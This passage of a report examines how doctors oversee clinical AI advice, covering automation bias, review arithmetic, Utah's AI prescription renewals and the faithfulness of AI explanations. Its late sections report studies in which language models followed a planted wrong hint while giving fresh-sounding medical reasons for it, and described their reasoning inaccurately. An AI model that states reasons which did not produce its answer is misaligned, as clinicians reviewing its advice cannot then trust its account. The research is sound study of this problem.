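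A hospital could run a trial using MASAI's design. Software would sort the cases, two specialists would decide the simple ones, and the full tumor board would discuss the rest. In the comparison group, the full board would discuss every case. This could be valuable at a hospital like Manipal, where the board lacked time for five out of six cases. The difficulty is choosing how large a fall in survival the trial must rule out. If 70% of patients normally survive two years, ruling out a fall of five percentage points would take about 1,300 patients per group. But a fall of that size would mean one more death for every 20 patients, and ruling out a fall of one point would take about 33,000 patients per group.

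## Physician oversight and its limits

In nearly all the trials with live patients, a clinician decided whether to follow the software's advice. Companies and hospitals often cite this as the safeguard against the software's mistakes, as Memorial Sloan Kettering did when it defended Watson in 2018. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, points out that the safeguard depends on people reviewing the advice effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

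### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a program recommends cisplatin for Mrs. Dunn, whose kidneys are weak. To stop the mistake, the reviewing doctor needs access to her record, because her kidney results may not appear next to the recommendation. The doctor also needs enough expertise in cancer drugs to recognize the danger and choose a substitute, as well as time to check the recommendation and authority to refuse it. The doctor must also have some idea of the right treatment that did not come from the software.

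A doctor who lacks any of these can still click "approve", and the record will look the same as it would after a careful check. Authority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. Penda Health ranked its clinical officers by how well they resolved red alerts, which encouraged them to act on good advice but also gave them a reason to comply with alerts they thought were wrong.

### Four ways to arrange the review

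| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor decides, then sees the AI's advice | The doctor forms an independent view | It takes longer, and the doctor may defend a poor first answer |
| The doctor sees the AI's advice before deciding | The advice can raise a possibility the doctor would have missed | The advice influences what the doctor looks for |
| The doctor signs off a finished plan | A mistake can be stopped before it reaches the patient | Approving without reading is easy |
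| Someone audits decisions afterwards | Patterns appear that no single case would reveal | It comes too late for the patients in the audit |

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI answers first. They randomly assigned 70 US doctors either to see a customized GPT-4's advice before answering or to answer first and revise after seeing it. Each doctor worked through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps without knowing which group each answer came from.

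Doctors who saw the advice first averaged 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the advice and 82% afterwards, though some of that gain may have come from taking a second look. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the advice first scored about nine points higher (95% interval 1 to 16).

This result seems to favor showing the advice first, but the trial can't show which order protects patients better when the advice is wrong. The researchers inserted no mistakes into the advice, and GPT-4 scored 87% by itself (90% in the paper's summary), so a doctor who just copied it would have done well.

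Doctors who answered first and then used the chatbot for a second opinion pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyze the case before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answers influenced its analysis anyway. If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis, the model may repeat it and seem to confirm it. Giving the model only the case would avoid this.

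Utah is trying sign-off and then audit on prescription renewals. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for $4 through Doctronic, an AI service that covers about 190 medicines. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's doctors are to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system handles renewals without review and refers a request to a clinician only when its own rules require it. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without harm would still be compatible with a true harm rate as high as 1.2%, and 1,250 with a rate as high as 0.24%.

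### When review makes decisions worse

Physician review can increase the number of bad decisions. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 20, but also wrongly overturns 4% of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 38. The total is 58 bad decisions, compared with 50 without review.

Review reduces the number of bad decisions only if:

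error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct recommendations overturned

For this reviewer, the two sides are equal when 6.25% of the recommendations are wrong. The table shows how the result changes with the numbers.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Bad decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 4% | 58 |
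| 50 | 80% | 4% | 48 |
| 50 | 60% | 2% | 39 |
| 100 | 60% | 4% | 76 |
| 20 | 60% | 4% | 47 |
| 20 | 60% | 1% | 18 |

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors but overturns 4% of correct advice prevents a net 24 bad decisions per 1,000 recommendations when 100 of them are wrong. When only 20 are wrong, the same reviewer adds a net 27 bad decisions. If a hospital leaves its review process unchanged while the software improves, the review could therefore go from helpful to harmful without the hospital noticing.

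However, a count of decisions leaves out how serious each mistake is. Giving bevacizumab to a man who is bleeding could kill him, while replacing a good drug with a slightly less effective one usually does much less harm. In the original example, review prevents 30 errors but causes 38 wrong overrides, so it is worthwhile if the average error does at least 1.3 times as much harm as the average wrong override.

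Some overrides do no harm. In the Bangkok study, over a third of the disagreements between Watson and the clinicians were between two acceptable treatments. If the same share of the 38 overrides swapped one acceptable treatment for another, the total would fall from 58 to about 44, and review would help again.

A second opinion on the rejected recommendations would help more. The reviewer in the example rejects 68 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong and 38 are correct. If another doctor reviews only those 68 and judges 80% of them correctly, about 34 bad decisions remain out of 1,000. A tumor board could review them without discussing the other 932 patients.

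### Doctors working with language models

Early experiments found that doctors gained little from a model that outperformed them. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave written cases to 50 doctors and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers suggested that the doctors were not skilled enough at questioning the model. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, so the trial is now mainly useful for what it showed about doctors.

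A later trial tested decisions about patients' care, which are closer to a tumor board's work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions on five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored about six points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, which a busy clinic might not allow.

The largest gain came from a trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. All 60 doctors had trained in AI, and those with access to a language model scored 27.5 points higher than those without. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a talk at a Saudi university, credits this gain to the training. But because both groups were trained, the trial measured the effect of access to the model and can't show how much the training added.

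*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized evidence comes from written cases like these. The doctor receives all the relevant facts and has no other patients waiting. Such a test compares two groups of doctors fairly, but it probably overstates how carefully a doctor would check advice in a clinic.

### When the advice is wrong

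Automation bias is much older than chatbots. Researchers first described it in aviation, and doctors have long encountered it with the automated readings from electrocardiogram (ECG) machines. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which these machines wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

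*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
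|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The suggestions in the experiment were wrong 30% of the time, and a product with that error rate would be unlikely to reach a clinic, so the experiment does not estimate how often bad suggestions mislead radiologists in practice. A better product would make fewer bad suggestions, but radiologists would also have more reason to trust each one.

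*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar test with a language model. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

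Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received error-free advice. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the doctors with flawed advice were right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. The figure was probably lower among those who read the wrong advice, since some never opened it.

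KAUST's announcement describes this result as a fall compared with unassisted doctors, but both groups had AI advice. The trial shows that errors in the advice cause errors by doctors, even after training. It doesn't show whether doctors would do better without AI than with an AI that makes mistakes. An error rate of half the cases is also far higher than is usual for current models.

Warnings can help doctors judge AI recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 trained doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those without the aids (95% interval 1.4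 to 13.9). The traffic light works only if the other models detect the error. If they had all learned the same outdated treatment, the light would be green and the doctor would have even more reason to accept the recommendation.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some reassuring evidence from live care. It tested PreA, a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists, and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between specialists' notes written with and without its help. This is evidence against specialists copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot's assessment usually matched the specialist's, and a comparison of averages could miss the few patients for whom a doctor accepted a bad assessment.

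### Do doctors lose skill?

Doctors who use software every day might become worse at working without it, and then worse at checking it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

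The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that doctors performed without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could still explain part of the fall. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, a smaller share than before it arrived. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the patients and working conditions had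 changed. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy stayed the same.

The speed of the fall is also a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such doctors would hardly change in a few months for reasons unrelated to the software, but a real loss of skill caused by the software is also harder to believe in so short a time. A lapse of attention is more plausible. A doctor used to seeing the software mark each growth may search less carefully without the marks, and could probably correct this with a reminder or some practice.

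In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned that factors other than AI might explain the result. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, proposed that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the task when software reliably handles one part. They advised hospitals to schedule practice with the software off and to measure performance separately with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

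There is also evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal that doctors learn from detection software over time. Penda's clinical officers also seemed to learn from their software. A lasting loss of skill remains unproven, but the practice and separate measurement that van de Sande and colleagues recommend would place little burden on a hospital.

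### A hospital without oncologists

At UB Songdo, the Mongolian hospital without cancer specialists, doctors followed nearly all of Watson's advice. They could see their patients and presumably had the authority to refuse, but without expertise in cancer, they had little basis for judging independently which treatment was best.

A specialist would probably have rejected Watson's advice more often than the generalists at UB Songdo did. The panel in Bangkok rejected about a quarter of Watson's options, although the comparison is imperfect because UB Songdo used a version that the Bangkok hospital had adapted. Generalists who can't judge the advice will accept nearly all of it whether it is excellent or poor, so their agreement is no evidence of its quality.

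Following Watson may still have been the best choice those doctors had. Suppose the software is right for 75% of patients and a generalist choosing alone is right for 50%. If the generalist overrides one recommendation in five without being able to tell good advice from bad, the share of patients who get the right treatment falls to 70%. The software helps most where doctors are least able to check it, which is also where a serious fault is most likely to go unnoticed.

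Shortly after leaving IBM, Andrew Norden told reporters for an article that appeared in Scientific American that no computing system for cancer care was ready for use "without a measure of expert human oversight". By that standard, UB Songdo hospital needed a specialist elsewhere to review Watson's advice. But if an oncologist in Bangkok could have reviewed every case in full, the hospital would have needed Watson much less.

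A cheaper solution is to divide the work between generalists and a remote specialist. Generalists can check that the data entered match the patient's chart, that the kidney test results are recent, and that the patient isn't bleeding. They can also find bevacizumab's boxed warning without being oncologists. The specialist could then review the riskiest treatments before patients receive them and audit a sample of the others.

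### The case for requiring a doctor's review

The most important argument for mandatory review is that a doctor can learn facts the software never receives. For example, none of the forms had a question about whether Mrs. Dunn plays the piano. A more accurate model would still lack such facts, because they have to come from a conversation or an examination. A model that interviews patients could collect some of them, as Microsoft hopes MAI-DxO will.

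Faulty software also gives the same bad advice at every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. When doctors check the advice, each of them has a separate chance to discover the fault. With Watson, customers helped to identify unsafe recommendations, and doctors in Shanghai got other faults corrected. If hospitals had followed Watson's advice without a doctor's review, IBM would have learned of these problems later or not at all.

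The evidence for unsupervised use is also thin. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) in *Nature Medicine*, language models have matched or outperformed clinicians in some trials, but most of those trials used simulated cases and don't establish safety in real care. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

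A human clinician alone is not a safe standard either, though Whyte may be right about what patients want. The patient with chest pain who died in Penda's first study had seen an officer without access to the software's alerts. Nobody knows whether the alerts would have helped, but the case is a reason to want both the clinician and the software.

A more serious objection is that a law requiring a doctor's signature can't ensure that the doctor reviews the case carefully. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes how covering clinicians at American clinics often work through a queue of renewal requests for long-term conditions, approving them with little review of recent tests. Most states also let pharmacists issue emergency refills based only on the record of past refills. Requiring a doctor to approve the software's renewals in the same way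 would add cost and delay without adding much safety.

Delay can also harm patients. The memorandum cites estimates that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and that failure to take prescribed medicine contributes to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Under a strict rule requiring an oncologist to review every recommendation, generalists would have treated UB Songdo's patients without the software.

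The review arithmetic also counts against mandatory review, because it implies that full review will do more harm than good once the software is accurate enough. Defenders can meet much of this objection by narrowing the reviewer's task. If doctors could reject a recommendation only for a contraindication, a wrong fact or the patient's refusal, they might catch only 30% of the errors but overturn just 0.5% of the correct advice. With 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000, there would be about 40 bad decisions, compared with 58 under full review. The errors caught would probably include many of the most dangerous ones.

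### The case for letting proven systems act alone

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, adding a doctor to correct it is likely to make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, and maybe many, medical tasks by 2030.

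Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes the evidence from Emanuel and his co-authors. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining people with AI improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors partly blame these results on a widespread distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among experts. The Penda trial fits this explanation because officers often set aside advice that reviewers judged sound.

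Since the essay appeared, MAI-DxO's large lead over physicians in the *Science* study has strengthened the premise that AI can outperform doctors. The conclusion that the doctor should therefore be removed is less well supported. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone did not score significantly higher than the doctors who worked with it. The experiments also mostly compare average accuracy, which gives a fatal mistake the same weight as a trivial one. A doctor who makes the whole decision with AI advice has a much broader role than one who can only stop a contraindicated drug, so poor results in the broader role aren't direct evidence against the narrower one.

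Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji adds that medicine's decades of trying to improve the quality of care give reason for caution. Better performance on one step of care often fails to improve patients' health, and the Penda trial is a recent example. Emanuel's essay also claims that AI is eroding doctors' skills, which is more than the Polish colonoscopy study it relies on can support. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check their choice of studies, but they don't make the argument wrong.

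Their most persuasive example is a 2023 randomized trial with real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care by physicians. Adjusting insulin is a narrow task, a blood sugar reading soon shows whether a dose was wrong, and the next dose can correct it. Choosing Mrs. Dunn's chemotherapy is a broader task, and a poor choice may become apparent only when it is too late to try the better drug.

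Renewing a prescription is closer to adjusting insulin, because it repeats a decision a doctor has already made. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) presents the Doctronic pilot as a response to high costs and a shortage of doctors. Many doctors have opposed it. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called in March for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. The pilot's oversight board consisted of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

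In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded part of the critics' argument. A patient's full record matters most for long-term conditions, because a dose that was safe last year may be too high if the kidneys have since weakened. The office still recommended encouraging patients to share their records without requiring it, reasoning that the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list, asking patients about bleeding before renewing blood thinners, and referring any worrying answer to a doctor.

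The results so far are hard to interpret. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that an earlier agreement figure of 99% helped persuade the state to start the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the early results came from a small sample judged by Doctronic's own physicians, and that the state has begun an independent review.

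These agreement figures have the same weakness as Watson's, and another if the reviewing doctors see only what the software sees. If a patient's latest kidney test is missing, the doctor and the software can both wrongly approve the renewal. Even so, Utah is expanding the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots by four companies, and two large health systems have signed on. With that many patients, the state could check whether people need hospital care more often in the months after an AI renewal than similar patients who renewed through their own doctors.

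## Whether a doctor can check the reasons for a recommendation

When a program recommends a drug such as carboplatin and displays its reasons, judging those reasons may be much easier for an oncologist than working out the best treatment from scratch. That depends on what the program displays, because programs present several kinds of information as reasons, and some are of little use for catching a mistake.

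### Causes, evidence and plausible accounts

The cause of a recommendation is whatever in the patient's data and the model produced it. If the program switches from carboplatin to cisplatin when someone changes Mrs. Dunn's kidney result to normal, that result was a cause. Supporting evidence is outside information that bears on whether the treatment is right, such as a guideline passage about patients with weak kidneys. A plausible account is text written to fit the recommendation, such as a paragraph saying that carboplatin will protect her kidneys. The account may be accurate, but a language model could write the same paragraph after picking carboplatin only because most 75-year-olds in its training data received it.

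In a program built from hand-written rules, the branch of the decision tree that the program follows produces the recommendation, and the guideline passage behind that branch is the evidence for it. With Watson and language models, there is no guarantee that the reasons displayed are the ones that produced the recommendation.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the important causes of an output and correctly describes how they relate, though it need not list every computation. In one of the paper's examples, researchers examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, as it added 36 and 59. They found that it partly used a memorized pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That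 is a valid way to add, but the description left out part of what the model did.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be correct and complete without having caused its answer. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes, because reading the reasoning more carefully won't show this.

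### A taxane for the wrong patient

Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, sometimes asked Watson for Oncology about a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug that Kang normally used only when cancer had spread to the nodes. Scientific American reported that the supporting study Watson displayed showed the drug worked in patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes. Kang could not find out from Watson why it had recommended the drug.

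It looks as though Watson had misread the study. But its rankings came from training cases, and a separate search attached the literature, so the study was not the cause of the recommendation. At least three causes would fit what Kang saw:

- The New York specialists may have preferred a taxane for some patients without lymph node disease, perhaps because of another feature of the tumor.
- The training set may have contained too few patients like Kang's, so that the model treated them like patients with more advanced cancer.
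- Someone may have entered the lymph node result wrongly.

Kang should give some thought to a recommendation that reflects a specialist's preference, ignore one that results from a gap in the training, and get a new one if a data error needs correcting. The screen could have shown the same study in all three cases.

Kang could have checked the entry, then changed the lymph node status and run the case again. An unchanged recommendation would have suggested that the nodes had little effect on the model's recommendation. He still would not have known whether a taxane was right for his patient, because the drug could be right even if the citation was poorly chosen. A well-matched study would have been better evidence for the drug, but it would have revealed no more about why the model recommended it.

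### Heatmaps in the 2023 experiment

Developers of software that reads images often explain its output with a heatmap, a colored overlay marking the areas that most influenced the result. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible.

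Each clinician saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see heatmaps as well. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
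|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Deliberately biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps showed the model's fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density (a sign of age), when the model was supposed to detect pneumonia in the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia when shown these heatmaps.

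The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about two points could be due to chance (95% interval from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 better). The heatmaps therefore did not prevent all of the harm, but they may have prevented a useful part of it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites only the 9.1-point fall, which could give the impression that the heatmaps caused it.

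A smaller study, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, also found little benefit from heatmaps. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. These results concern images and an older kind of explanation, whereas doctors now more often see references and paragraphs of reasoning.

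### Whether the citations support the claims

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Kang's study existed but did not suit the user's situation.

Language models that cite from memory often give references that can't be found. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 40 medical questions, asking for references in various formats. In the standard formats, between 17% and 55% of the references matched no article in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Of GPT-5's references that did match an article, 45% to 53% did not support the claim. The program that checked for support used only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full articles.

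Searching the web before answering helps a model cite sources that support its statements, but many statements remain unsupported. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 common medical questions. When GPT-4o used web search, its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. OpenAI has since released much better models.

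A newer test used easier material but held the models to a stricter standard. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to answer 222 questions and attach an exact quotation to every claim, so that a doctor could verify the claim without opening another document.

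| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | Claims fully supported by the quotation or by other text the model had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

In most of the failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For instance, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation covered the drug, dose and purpose but not the week. Claude Opus 5's low score does not mean that 63% of its claims were false or invented. The last column suggests that the missing support was usually elsewhere in the guideline, although another language model did the searching.

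The error closest to Kang's case is what Zhang, Chen and colleagues call scope inflation, in which a claim covers a wider group of patients than its source does. It was rare, occurring in 115 of the 7,049 claims with an exact quotation, or 1.6%. But the researchers wrote the questions to be answerable from the guidelines, and a model may be more likely to make this error when it has no suitable passage.

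### Whether stated reasoning reflects the cause

Many language models write out steps before their answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. Researchers often assume that these steps show how the model actually reached its answer. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on the technique and found that 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%) relied on this assumption for their methods or safety claims.

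*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered, listed up to five reasons, and quoted the words in the question behind each reason. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor would also keep the same answer after losing one. Afolabi and colleagues note that removing clues one at a time cannot measure their combined effect.

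Their second test is more telling. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Correct without the hint | Correct with the wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost never |

GPT-5 and Gemini usually followed the hint and then gave medical reasons for the wrong answer. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so it is not surprising that they deferred to an explicit statement. But a referral letter can contain a similar statement, such as an earlier doctor's mistaken diagnosis. If the model repeats that diagnosis and gives reasons that seem new, the next doctor may believe that two independent opinions agree.

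Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests like this can exaggerate the problem, because a model may omit the hint and still describe other things that influenced it. Training can also help. In one comparison they cite, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. But a doctor still cannot tell from a single answer whether something important is missing.

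### Do explanations make oversight effective?

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their software's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. For this to protect patients, four things have to be true:

1. The explanation shows what caused the recommendation.
2. When the recommendation is wrong, the explanation contains a visible fault.
3. The doctor notices the fault.
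4. The doctor then rejects the wrong recommendation, without also rejecting many correct ones.

Watson's attached articles did not meet the first condition, and language models' stated reasoning often doesn't either. The biased model's heatmaps largely met it. A doctor can still judge a single recommendation without knowing what caused it. If a model writes that cisplatin would endanger Mrs. Dunn's kidneys, her oncologist can check the test result and the drug's label, and the reason is a good one however the model arrived at it. Knowing the cause matters more for predicting whether the program will protect the next patient with weak kidneys.

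The second premise was true only about half the time in an experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, saw the answer and sources from CORA, a language-model system that retrieves documents, and could then revise their own answers. They also rated whether the sources supported CORA's answer. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. The published percentages imply the following counts:

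| Majority view of CORA's sources | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported its answer | 143 | 11 |
| None supported its answer | 25 | 13 |

Eleven of the 24 wrong answers had a source that most raters thought supported the answer. A physician who looked only for unsupported answers would have missed those 11.

The Michigan experiment is the best evidence against the third premise, because clinicians still followed the model when its fault was visible on the screen. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. Better training might help, but the experiment did not test training.

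As for the fourth premise, if CORA's physicians had rejected every answer without a supporting source, they would have avoided 13 wrong answers but discarded 25 right ones. Physicians were also misled more often when a source seemed to support CORA's answer. When a physician's own answer was right and CORA's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if one did. These numbers are small, and the sources may not have been what persuaded the physicians, because a physician already persuaded by an answer may be more likely to see support for it in the source.

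Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that explanations help, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work on 20 difficult cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

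Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures on errors give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without it. The reasoning may also have persuaded radiologists to accept correct diagnoses they would otherwise have doubted.

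Explanations can therefore raise average accuracy without making doctors better at catching mistakes. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from the clinical research that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to advice but don't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. It also describes skin diagnosis experiments in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

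### Reliability without explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because they had good evidence that it worked. By the same reasoning, a hospital should care whether a program's recommendations help patients, and an explanation adds little once a good trial has tested this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* similarly argues that verification is a more dependable basis for trust than explanation.

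This argument is right about the decision to adopt a program. A hospital should choose a well-tested program that gives no reasons over an untested one that gives eloquent reasons. But the argument could not have justified adopting Watson, because hospitals bought it without a trial showing that it improved care.

A record of 95% accuracy does not show a doctor which patients are in the other 5%. Aspirin tablets from a good factory are nearly identical, but a program produces a new recommendation for each patient, from data that may be wrong. Supporting evidence can help the doctor judge which recommendations to trust. CORA was right on 88% of the 192 questions overall, but on 93% when most raters found a supporting source and 66% when they did not. A physician with limited time should look harder at recommendations without a supporting source.

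Explanations also help developers. A model that uses age as a shortcut for pneumonia may score well at a hospital where most pneumonia patients are old. A heatmap centered on the bones, which can show age, gives developers a reason to test the model on younger patients before release. Developers have more time to study such a pattern than a doctor seeing a patient.

### What a doctor can check during a consultation

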